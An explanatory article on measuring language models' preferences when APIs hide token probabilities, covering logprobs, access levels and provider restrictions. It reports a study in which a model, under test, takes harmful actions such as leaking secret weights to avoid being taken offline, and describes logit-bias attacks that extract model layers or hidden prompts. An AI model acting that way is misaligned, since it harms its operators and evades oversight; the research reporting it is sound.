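# Measuring a model's internal preferences when token probabilities are hidden

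## What are token probabilities, and what counts as a model's preference?

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers use these probabilities to measure which answer a model prefers and by how much. They ask a question with two labelled options, compare the probabilities of the two labels, and treat the option with the more probable label as the model's preference. But outsiders usually reach the strongest models through an API, an interface through which a company's servers return the model's output, and many of these APIs now return only text. Without the probabilities, evaluators have to estimate the model's preference indirectly. They can ask the same question many times and count the answers, ask the model how sure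 it is, have it choose between many pairs of options, time its replies, or consult a second model whose probabilities they can see.

These methods are all substitutes for a hidden probability. Whether that probability counts as a preference depends on how one defines "preference".

### From a prompt to a probability

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set out the computation in steps. The model splits the prompt into tokens and maps each to a long list of numbers. A stack of layers revises these lists in the light of the surrounding tokens, and a final layer turns the result into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. It can be any real number, and a higher one means a likelier next token. The softmax formula converts logits into probabilities:

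P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user can often set. The exponential makes every score positive and keeps their order, and the division makes them add up to one. A sampler draws a token at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call the probability of a token given its context the fundamental unit of a model's computation. Because these probabilities depend on the context, a reworded prompt has its own distribution.

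APIs that return token probabilities give them as logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. Logarithms are practical because long texts have tiny probabilities. For example, a text of fifty words, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 0.00001. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines the logprob at temperature T = 1, whatever temperature the sampler uses.

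A prompt might offer a model two tasks, A (inventing metaphors) and B (sorting a list of names), and ask for the letter of the task it would rather do. If the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2 at T = 1, the logprobs are −0.223 and −1.609. Their difference, 1.386, is the logit margin, which is the logit of A minus the logit of B. It equals ln 4 because A is four times as likely as B. Logprobs and raw logits give the same margin because both labels share the softmax denominator, which cancels. The probability of A can be recovered from a margin m as 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), usually written σ(m).

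The sampler divides the margin by the temperature, T. At T = 0.5 the margin doubles to 2.773, the odds become 16 to 1, and the probability of A rises to 0.941. At T = 2 the probability falls to 0.667. Close to T = 0 the sampler picks A practically every time. The model itself is the same in every case, which is why Keeling and Street worry about inferring anything about a model from how often it gives an answer. They suggest using T = 1, the one setting they consider not arbitrary because developers typically train at that value, and a sampler that does not cut off unlikely tokens.

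With real prompts, the model may start its reply with something other than A or B, such as "I" or "Both". Say the raw probabilities are 0.72 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.10 for everything else. The answer-token probability of A is its probability after rescaling the two labels to sum to one, which is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) separately track the total probability on the offered labels, here 0.90. This total is worth reporting alongside the rescaled number, because a model with 0.08 on A and 0.02 on B also has an answer-token probability of 0.8 but would start its reply with something other than A or B nine times out of ten.

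### Three things called preference

In the narrowest sense, a model's preference for an answer is the share of probability that answer gets under one exact prompt. Jaipersaud and Creager call this the prompt-level preference in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) and estimate it in two ways. In what they call the logit view, they read the probabilities of the answer labels. In the sampling view, they collect open-ended responses, use a classifier to sort them by the choice each one expresses, and count the responses for each choice. In the running example, the prompt-level preference for A is 0.8.

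Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax sampling is equivalent to a random utility model, a standard economic account of choice in which a chooser adds a random shock to the utility of each option and takes the highest total. The logits are the utilities, and the temperature scales the shocks. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but anyone with an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can read the logits directly. The equivalence is exact, but it holds for every token a model emits, including "Paris" after "The capital of France is", so it does not by itself make a logit a preference. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat transitivity and the other axioms of rational choice as restrictions to test, which the architecture does not guarantee.

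A stronger claim is that the model is disposed to choose a metaphor task over a sorting task across wordings, option orders and settings. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use "preference" in this sense in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model start on the task it picked. They randomized which task appeared first and estimated the effect of position separately, because it was large in several models.

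Suppose the options in the running example are swapped, so that sorting is now A. If the model still gives A a probability of 0.8, metaphors get 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, which averages to 0.5. The original 0.8 then reflected a bias towards a letter or a place in the list rather than a preference for metaphors. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies this test to 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term rewards. It counts a choice that flips with the order or the labels as a response to surface form. This problem was severe in several model families when the time horizon was one to five years.

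Jaipersaud and Creager call the average over orders and paraphrases the protocol-level preference. They point out that the result depends on what one averages. If metaphors get a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the mean probability is 0.6, but the mean logit margin is 0.490, which converts to a probability of 0.620.

Researchers still dispute how far models have stable dispositions. Buchanan and Foster found that twelve models ranked investments consistently, but that moving an option, or adding a third that was plainly worse, changed how strongly a model favoured one over another. Such shifts reverse a choice only when the model is nearly indifferent. If the probability of choosing option A is 0.8, a shift of one logit against A lowers it to 0.60 and A still leads, whereas a probability of 0.6 would fall to about 0.35. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language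 model preferences* (2026) reports a deeper problem, which is that pairwise choices can form cycles that no single ranking explains. One possible cause is that a model mixes several rankings, each consistent in itself. Huang and Diggans (2026) report more reassuring results in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. Nine open-weight models generated preferences about flights, restaurants and consumer products, and the most probable outcomes settled quickly under repeated sampling. The choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. These results are good evidence that models have stable favourites in simulated consumer choices, but weaker evidence that the strength of a preference between two options is also stable.

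Repeated sampling and the other substitutes for token probabilities are meant to estimate the prompt-level preference directly. To show a disposition, an evaluator also needs evidence that the preference persists when the labels are swapped, the prompt is reworded, and the setting changes, preferably including settings where the model has to act on its choice.

People also use "preference" in a sense close to the ordinary one, to mean a value or interest that belongs to the model and whose satisfaction could matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, attributed to an agent. In philosophy, mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind and that machines lack them, even when a machine's behaviour looks like choice. Functionalists define preferences by the role they play in weighing options and motivating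 action, so they can allow that machines have them.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use theories of desire to address the same question. On a dispositional theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They argue that some existing systems qualify, namely language models inside a program that stores memories, goals and plans. Their example is a simulated character with the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, who invited the neighbours and asked what they would like to do there. On a hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system without conscious experience would have no desires.

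Both theories are compatible with the model picking A with probability 0.8. They differ over what else must be true of the system for it to have a preference, so raising the probability to 0.999 would not settle the disagreement. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) found that what models said they liked often matched where they went in a virtual environment, more so in some models than in others. They similarly do not count this match as strong evidence of preferences in the more demanding senses.

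### Confidence that an answer is correct

Suppose the two options now answer a factual question, such as which of two rivers is longer, and the model again gives A a probability of 0.8. The probability is calculated the same way, but now there is a correct answer to compare it with. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as an internal estimate of the probability that a decision is correct. If a model's confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right.

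A researcher can correct a model's overconfidence. If the answers it gives with probability 0.941 are right only 80% of the time, dividing all the logits by 2 brings 0.941 down to 0.8. This is called temperature scaling, and Kumaran, Daw and colleagues fitted it on 1,000 factual questions before using their models' probabilities to measure confidence. The choice between metaphors and sorting can't be corrected this way, because it has no correct answer and so no accuracy rate to fit. Buchanan and Foster argue that analysis alone can't settle economic trade-offs between conflicting aims, and that a model can reason well without having any stable preference.

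Even on factual questions, different measures of a model's confidence can give different results. In experiments by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, four models also rated their confidence in their own answers on a ten-step scale, in a separate prompt. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did, but using both measures predicted when a model would decline to answer better than using the probabilities alone.

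Treating a logit margin as confidence also requires evidence, since a large margin might only reflect a bias towards one label. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using images in which they controlled how strongly the evidence favoured each answer. Among equally difficult images, larger margins went with more correct answers. As the images got easier, margins grew on correct answers and shrank on errors, as they would for an ideal observer with noisy evidence. In complex visual reasoning, the margin still predicted correctness, but the full pattern did not appear. The "preference" signal they contrast with confidence is a rough score for one answer over another and doesn't imply wanting an outcome. Researchers can run this test only when they know the right answers, so they can't use it on the choice between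 metaphors and sorting.

Keeling and Street raise the more basic objection that these probabilities are assigned to tokens, not to the propositions that confidence is about. The 0.8 is the probability that the next token is "A", and it takes a further argument to conclude that the model has a degree of belief of 0.8 that river A is longer. *Are language models rational?* (2024) also distinguishes the probability of the next token from strength of belief.

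Much of the research on substitutes for token probabilities uses questions with right answers, so it is about a model's confidence rather than its preferences. A method that works for confidence may well work for a choice between tasks, since both kinds of answer come from the same softmax, but this needs to be tested.

### Levels of access

Auditors borrow their terms for access from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, where a user sends inputs and sees outputs, from grey-box access to some of the inner workings and white-box access to everything, including the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes logprobs, logits, the activations of inner neurons and the ability to fine-tune as grey-box access. That category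 is too broad here, so the table divides access into finer levels and applies these finer levels to the running example, with all the probability on the two labels.

| Access | What the evaluator receives | What it reveals in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A letter | One draw per call; about 80 As in 100 calls at T = 1 |
| Chosen token's logprob | A letter and its logprob | −0.223 when the draw is A; how the other 0.2 divides stays unknown until a call draws B |
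| Top few logprobs | Logprobs of the likeliest tokens | −0.223 and −1.609 in one call, hence the margin of 1.386 |
| Full logits | A raw score for every token | The margin, and the probability of every other way to begin the reply |
| Weights | The model itself | All of the above for any prompt, plus the internal activations |

Each level of access includes the ones above it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks access to weights as strictly stronger than access to logprobs, and access to logprobs as stronger than black-box access. For evaluators, the largest step is from text to logprobs. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with logprobs can directly estimate a distribution that black-box evaluators have to build up by sampling.

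If B is not on the list of top logprobs, the evaluator learns only that B is no more likely than the last token listed. A label may also be spread over several tokens, such as "A" with and without a space in front, and the evaluator has to add up their probabilities. Logprobs also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and saw the logprob of a given token fluctuate around its average. They attribute such fluctuations to other requests in the same batch and to differences in hardware and software. The hidden 0.8 may therefore not be reproducible to three decimal places from one call to the next.

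Companies have rarely returned probabilities for more than the few most likely tokens. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns up to five alternatives at each position, and Chauvin and colleagues later found APIs that return between 5 and 20. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports that no known production API returned the full set of logits, and many providers now return no probabilities.

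## Which APIs still return token probabilities, and why do others hide them?

In late 2026, OpenAI returns logprobs only when a model answers without reasoning first. Anthropic lists no setting for them, and Google's support has changed between Gemini versions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute every probability. Commercial APIs used to return more information, but providers restricted it, partly because researchers found out how much can be learned from a few probabilities.

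### What early APIs gave away

OpenAI's first API, which opened in 2020 with GPT-3, returned logprobs for the most likely tokens and let users raise or lower any token's logit. An option called echo also returned logprobs for the tokens in the user's prompt, so evaluators could score any sentence, including one the model would almost never write. In 2023 OpenAI stopped allowing echo and logprobs in the same request. It launched its chat API without logprobs in March of that year and added them in December. In September 2024 it withheld them again from o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes text for its own use, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer.

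Meanwhile, researchers were studying what outsiders could learn from token probabilities. Businesses often put confidential instructions before a user's message, and these instructions affect the probability of every token that follows. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct a prompt from the next-token probabilities it produced. Using the full distribution from Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model, they recovered 27% of prompts word for word.

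Probabilities also carry information about the model itself. Carlini and colleagues exploited this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The model's last layer computes the logits with a single multiplication:

z = W x

Here x is the hidden state (the h numbers that enter the last layer), W is a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z is the list of logits. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is only a few thousand. Every z is a combination of the same h columns of W, whatever the prompt. An attacker who collects more than h lists of logits and counts how many are linearly independent gets h, the width of the model. The attacker can also recover W from the same data, up to an unknown linear transformation.

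Carlini and colleagues extracted this matrix from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same property in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096. They pointed out that customers can also use it to detect when a provider silently swaps the model, because each model's logits lie in their own subspace.

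These attacks recovered only one layer out of dozens, which was not enough to run a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they revealed a design choice that OpenAI had kept secret, and a student could have afforded to run them.

### How a known bias reveals a hidden probability

The attacks needed logits for the whole vocabulary, but APIs returned only a handful per call, so the attacks used logit bias to recover the rest. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, a user can set a bias between −100 and 100 for a token, which the API adds to that token's logit before sampling.

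Suppose a token has a hidden probability p, and the user adds b to its logit. This multiplies the token's odds by exp(b). If the API reports the new probability, q, one line of algebra recovers the old one:

p / (1 − p) = exp(−b) × q / (1 − q)

For example, a token with a probability of 0.0001 is unlikely to be among the top five. A bias of 10 raises its probability to 0.688, which puts it at the top. Its odds are now about 2.2 to 1, and dividing them by exp(10), or about 22,026, recovers the original 0.0001. An attacker can repeat this for every token in the vocabulary.

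OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The researchers suggested refusing any request that combines a logit bias with logprobs as one defence. A provider can also report the logprobs as they were before it applied the bias, so that q never appears.

Logit bias can reveal the margin between two answers even when the API returns only text. The model that gives metaphors (A) 0.8 and sorting (B) 0.2 nearly always answers A at a temperature close to 0. If an evaluator raises the logit of B, the answer flips to B when the bias passes the logit margin, 1.386. A binary search over biases from 0 to 10 locates the flip to within 0.01 in ten steps. Morris and colleagues used this kind of search to recover probabilities from APIs that return only the top token.

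This method needs both logit bias and temperature control, which some models have offered without logprobs. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tested the settings of gpt-5-chat-latest and found that it accepted a temperature and a logit bias but not logprobs. If the API actually applied the bias, an evaluator could have measured the margin without logprobs. OpenAI has since scheduled that model for shutdown on 23 July 2026.

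### Which models return logprobs now

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* instructs users to remove logprobs, temperature and top_p from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". Reasoning effort sets how much a model reasons before it answers, and top_p restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" level, so evaluators cannot get logprobs from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, but their logprobs then describe answers given without reasoning, which may differ from the answers they give after reasoning.

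OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Its API also rejects an effort of "none", according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*. If the GPT-6 rule still applies, the model returns no logprobs either.

Requests for logprobs can fail even where the rule allows them. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got errors when requesting logprobs from GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, although the same request had worked a few days earlier. A reply said that GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the token it had sampled but an empty list of alternatives. Users met these errors at the time, and the errors don't establish what OpenAI intended, but evaluators should test a model's logprobs before designing a study around them. With the GPT-5.4 fault, an evaluator could still have calculated the margin by repeating the question until each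 label had been sampled once.

OpenAI is also retiring older models that evaluators have relied on. In October 2026, its reference page listed GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on the 23rd, but GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date.

Anthropic's newest models give evaluators fewer controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, also from late November 2026, reasoning is always on and users must omit temperature, top_p and top_k, which, like top_p, limits the tokens the sampler may draw. The API also rejects prefilling, in which the user writes the start of the model's reply. Evaluators use prefilling to make the answer label the next token. Most customers can still restrict the model to one of two labels with structured outputs, which make a reply fit a set format. Claude Opus 5 is slightly more flexible because users can switch its reasoning off at effort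 level "high" or lower, but the API returns an error for any non-default temperature. Opus 5.5, like Fable 5.2, always reasons.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores temperature, top_p and top_k for Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error. A researcher who sends the same question through it at three temperatures would get three sets of samples from the same distribution, and might conclude that temperature makes no difference to the model.

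Google has removed and restored logprobs across versions of Gemini, so support in one version is poor evidence of support in the next. An evaluator who wants logprobs from Gemini 4 should send a test request to the exact model and service they plan to use.

| Provider and model | Date | Logprobs | Temperature | Can reasoning be switched off? | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | No, if the GPT-6 rule applies | Default only, if the GPT-6 rule applies | No, according to TrustList | Summaries, if as on GPT-5.5 |
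| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Nov 2026 | No | Default only | No | Summaries, if as on GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Nov 2026 | Only with reasoning off | Adjustable only with reasoning off | Yes | Summaries, if as on GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | No setting listed | Default only | No | Summaries on request |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | No setting listed | Default only | Yes, at "high" effort or lower | Summaries on request |
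| Google Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Varied between Gemini versions | Adjustable | On Flash, but not on Pro | Summaries on request |
| DeepSeek R1, through DeepSeek's API | 2025 | No | Ignored | No | Full trace |
| Open-weight model on one's own hardware | Any | Every token | Adjustable | Depends on the model | Full trace |

The entries on OpenAI's visible reasoning come from its guide *Reasoning models*, which dates from the time of GPT-5.5. OpenAI provides summaries of the reasoning on request but withholds the raw trace.

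Public weights don't guarantee logprobs through an API. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, but its own API returned an error when users asked for logprobs. An evaluator with enough hardware could download R1 and compute them. Others had to find a host that returned them, and many hosts do not. In their 2025 survey, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned logprobs. An endpoint is one provider's copy of one model, so an open-weight model with ten hosts can count ten times. The 23% therefore doesn't measure the share of all models, or of the strongest models, that return logprobs.

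OpenAI also sells the Decisions API, which returns a different kind of probability. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of this fast tool, built with GPT-6 Luna for questions with a fixed range of answers. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), one answer type estimates the probability that a condition is true, another picks one of the developer's options, and a third rates an input against ordered levels. The probability estimate might come from token probabilities, a separate calculation or extra training. An evaluator could compare it with Luna's own logprobs, since Luna can answer with reasoning off. Until someone does, the estimate can't be treated as an answer-token probability.

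### Why providers withhold them

Developers have been more open about why they hide reasoning traces than about why they hide logprobs. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it said it hid the raw trace for reasons of user experience, competitive advantage, and the chance to monitor the trace for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 in 2025 said that it returned summaries partly to prevent misuse. But in their current guides for GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, the two companies list restrictions on sampling settings without explaining them.

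The best evidence that developers worry about theft is that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024 after learning of a specific attack. That attack explains why a provider would stop users from combining logit bias with logprobs. It explains less well why a provider would refuse logprobs altogether, because the cheap version of the attack no longer works once the returned logprobs exclude the bias. OpenAI also still allows logprobs on several GPT-6 models, though it may have less to lose from the theft of those models than from the theft of Astra.

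Many outsiders suspect that providers hide token probabilities mainly to hinder distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Probabilities make distillation more efficient because one call can return what would take many text responses to estimate. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses this advantage by training a small model on a large one's full set of probabilities.

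Text alone is enough for distillation, however. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and they became much better at reasoning without using R1's probabilities. Withholding logprobs therefore makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. Hiding the reasoning trace probably protects a developer more, because the trace is what a competitor would want to train on. Some of Anthropic's other measures fit this explanation. A reasoning block from Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, and the API can decline requests under a category called "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic doesn't mention distillation in connection with either measure, so this is an inference.

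A developer that hides the trace also has to hide the logprobs of its tokens, since a list of the most likely tokens at each step would reveal most of it. The developer could still return logprobs for the final answer, but *Language Model Inversion* suggests that even this may carry some risk. If probabilities can reveal a hidden prompt, they might also reveal parts of a hidden trace. Morris and colleagues did not test this, and logprobs for a single answer label would give an attacker much less information than the full distributions they used.

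Engineering effort may also matter. The sampler already needs the probabilities to draw a token, but developers must still rank, store and send them, and keep the feature working as the system changes. That work seems small for one answer label and larger for thousands of tokens of reasoning. DeepSeek refused to return logprobs for R1 even though the weights were public and it returned the full reasoning trace. Since it had neither to protect, a practical reason is more likely. OpenAI's rule also partly supports a practical explanation, because it removes temperature and top_p along with logprobs, and fixing the temperature does little to stop theft. Developers may want reasoning models to run only at the settings they were trained and tested with.

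Protection against theft best explains the 2024 changes, while withholding logprobs during reasoning looks more like a mix of protecting the reasoning trace and keeping the product simple. The motive affects what evaluators can ask for. A developer worried about distillation could safely give a trusted auditor logprobs for a few thousand answer labels, because that is far too little data to train a competitor. If the obstacle is engineering, providing them would take staff time.

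### How much hiding protects

Hiding logprobs makes some attacks harder. Without logprobs or logit bias, an attacker can no longer read off the logits that Carlini and colleagues used to extract a layer. But *NightVision* (July 2026) estimated the size of models through restricted APIs, so a company that limits its API's outputs can't assume that its models' sizes will stay secret.

*NightVision* weakens the case for hiding token probabilities only where the aim is to keep the model's size secret. It is not evidence that anyone can steal a model through a text-only API, and a size estimate is worth much less to a competitor than a matrix of weights. Hiding the probabilities also restricts some users more than others. A well-funded competitor can still pay for millions of text responses and train on them, while an outside evaluator with a small budget loses a measurement that used to take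 one call.

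## Do answer-token probabilities show what a model prefers?

An answer-token probability measures how likely a reply is to begin with a particular answer. Evaluators usually want to know what the whole reply says or what the model does next, and either can differ from the answer the first token indicates, even in models that answer without reasoning first. A substitute that matches the hidden probability is useful only if that probability matches the model's choices.

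### Why the first token can differ from the answer

In the earlier example, the model gives a raw probability of 0.08 to A (metaphors), 0.02 to B (sorting) and 0.90 to other openings. If 30% of the longer replies with other openings choose metaphors and 70% choose sorting, the model chooses metaphors in 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.35 of all replies. The answer-token probabilities favour metaphors by four to one, but the model chooses sorting 65% of the time.

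Some longer replies choose neither option. The model may refuse, or write that both tasks sound fine. Rescaling leaves these replies out too.

When a model's reply to a multiple-choice question starts with "A", the "A" may be an ordinary word rather than an option label. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) gives the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C". An evaluator who reads only the first token would record A instead of C.

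Without labels, the main difficulty is that a model can word the same choice in many ways. Suppose a model has four ways of choosing metaphors, each with a probability of 0.15, and two ways of choosing sorting, each with a probability of 0.20. Its most probable reply is then one for sorting, even though it chooses metaphors 60% of the time. An evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of every wording with the same meaning, and there are far too many to list. Labels avoid most of this problem by giving each option one short name. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had models answer election surveys as particular voters, sometimes without lettered options. They had to add up the probabilities of "donald", "Tru" and other tokens that stood for Donald Trump.

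Some researchers instead write out a full sentence for each option and compare the sentences' probabilities, which makes the wording matter more. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues did this for ten sets of multiple-choice questions and 95 open-weight models in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026). Larger models were much better at answering the questions when prompted, but only slightly better at giving the true sentence the highest probability. When the researchers showed the models the question and the full list of choices before scoring each option, accuracy rose with model size about as steeply as it did for prompted answers. This favours scoring the options in the context of the question, although two methods with similar accuracy may still pick different options on some questions.

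In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested in two ways whether six models used the right pronouns for a person. One method compared the probabilities of fixed sentences with different pronouns, and the other let the model write its own continuation. The methods gave conflicting verdicts in 20.2% of individual cases. One reason the researchers suggest is that a model may be unlikely to write the fixed sentence at all, whichever pronoun it contains.

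### How often first tokens and text disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's most probable answer letter differs from the option it chooses in its full reply. They gave six chat models 414 survey questions on public issues, with the options in ten different orders, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply. The two differed on 66.2% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2.

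Refusals explained much of the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers on survey questions, but a considerable part remained when refusals were excluded. The smallest Llama 2 refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, yet its first-token probabilities still produced scorable answers. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in most of them but didn't remove it. Showing them a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" often increased it. After seeing that sample, the largest Llama 2 gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

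When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, written answers also changed less than first-token answers in five of the six models. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a model whose first tokens matched its text.

Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. Cappelletti and colleagues found that the most probable first token on MMLU was a valid label 85.9% of the time for Qwen 2 7B but only 9.5% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. When they started the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", the rate rose to 99.3% for Llama, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. A prefix can also backfire. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, Mistral 7B with a prefix had a probability below 0.0001 of giving a valid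 bare number.

The relative probabilities of answer labels can reflect what a model knows even when it is about to write something else. Without the prefix, Llama 3.1 8B began its answer with a label on fewer than 10% of MMLU questions, but the most probable of the four labels was still right 63.1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a case where the ratio was worthless. They quoted a reading-comprehension question in a prompt, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked in the same prompt how many of 100 readers would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost exactly 1, because it answered the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 0.000000000005,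 yet rescaling their probabilities produced a normal-looking forecast.

Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.493. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to 0.615. The prefix got the models to answer the right question, but their probabilities still weren't well calibrated, and the forecasts were slightly less accurate, by squared error, than predicting 50% every time.

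Guo and colleagues also tested a software tool that asks a model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability of "True". On trivia questions, "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most 0.00000005 in the Qwen3 models, and the tool's score was slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for both words raised the AUROC to 0.860. A tiny total therefore suggests that the model is about to write something else, but researchers can tell whether the ratio is still informative only by comparing it with outcomes. A choice between metaphors and sorting has no right answer, so the ratio should be compared with what the model chooses in its full replies.

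Ahnert and colleagues show in survey experiments that the format also matters. They reworded and reversed the answer options and measured how well each model agreed with itself, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the largest models, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, and adding "My answer is" raised this only to 0.32. Making the model fill in a fixed form with one of the options scored 0.74. The model also uses token probabilities to fill in the form, so this result is stronger evidence against reading them at the start of a reply than against using them at all. The models were playing voters, so the scores may not apply to choices a model makes as itself.

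### One conflict as a letter, a sentence and an agent task

The studies above mostly compare a letter with a written answer. Jaipersaud and Creager also tested how the model acted when faced with the same choice. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harmful acts, making 252 conflicts in which the model could keep its assigned goal only by doing harm. In one conflict, the model could avoid being taken offline for ten minutes by sending a company's secret model weights to an outsider. They tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, so their results may not hold for other models, including today's strongest.

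The logit view reads answer-token probabilities, averaged over five wordings and both option orders. The model's preferences were fairly systematic. Estimates of each goal's importance and each harm's severity from separate comparisons explained 56% of the variation in logit margins on conflicts left out of the fit.

For the sampling view, which counts free responses, a second model sorted each one into harm, refusal or neither. "Neither" includes asking a human to decide, finding a safe alternative and stopping without dealing with the conflict. A response resolves the conflict if it is either harmful or a refusal, which gives an identity:

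P(harm) = P(resolved) × P(harm, given resolved)

Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 40 are harmful actions, 10 are refusals and 50 are neither. It resolves the conflict in half of its responses and chooses harm in 80% of those, so its harm rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A second model that produces 40 harmful actions and 60 refusals has the same harm rate, but it resolves every conflict and chooses harm in only 40% of them. Safety tests often report only the harm rate, so they can't distinguish these two models. The answer-token probability corresponds to the share of resolved conflicts in which the model chooses harm, 0.8 for the first model and 0.4 for the second, because a forced choice doesn't allow "neither" as an answer.

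**From a letter to an action.** Jaipersaud and Creager had the model answer with one letter and then act by calling one of two simulated tools, one that did the harm and one that declined. They either let the model choose the letter or inserted one themselves. After an inserted letter for harm, the model took the harmful action about 98.1% of the time. After an inserted letter for refusal, it did so about 3.4% of the time. If w is the probability of choosing the letter for harm, the overall harm rate is therefore:

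P(harm) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × w

At the sampling temperature of 0.7, an answer-token probability of 0.8 becomes a w of 0.879, and the predicted harm rate is 0.866. Across all 252 conflicts, this formula predicted the model's actions almost perfectly.

This is weaker evidence for a stable preference than it looks. The letter stayed in the conversation while the model chose its action, and the model followed inserted letters almost regardless of the conflict. If a lasting preference had controlled the action, the model should often have acted against letters it would hardly ever have chosen itself, especially since the prompt allowed it to reconsider. The experiment shows that the model acts consistently with an answer it appears to have given. The letter's probability therefore predicts the action when the model states its choice first, but the experiment doesn't show that it does so when nobody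 asks for a letter.

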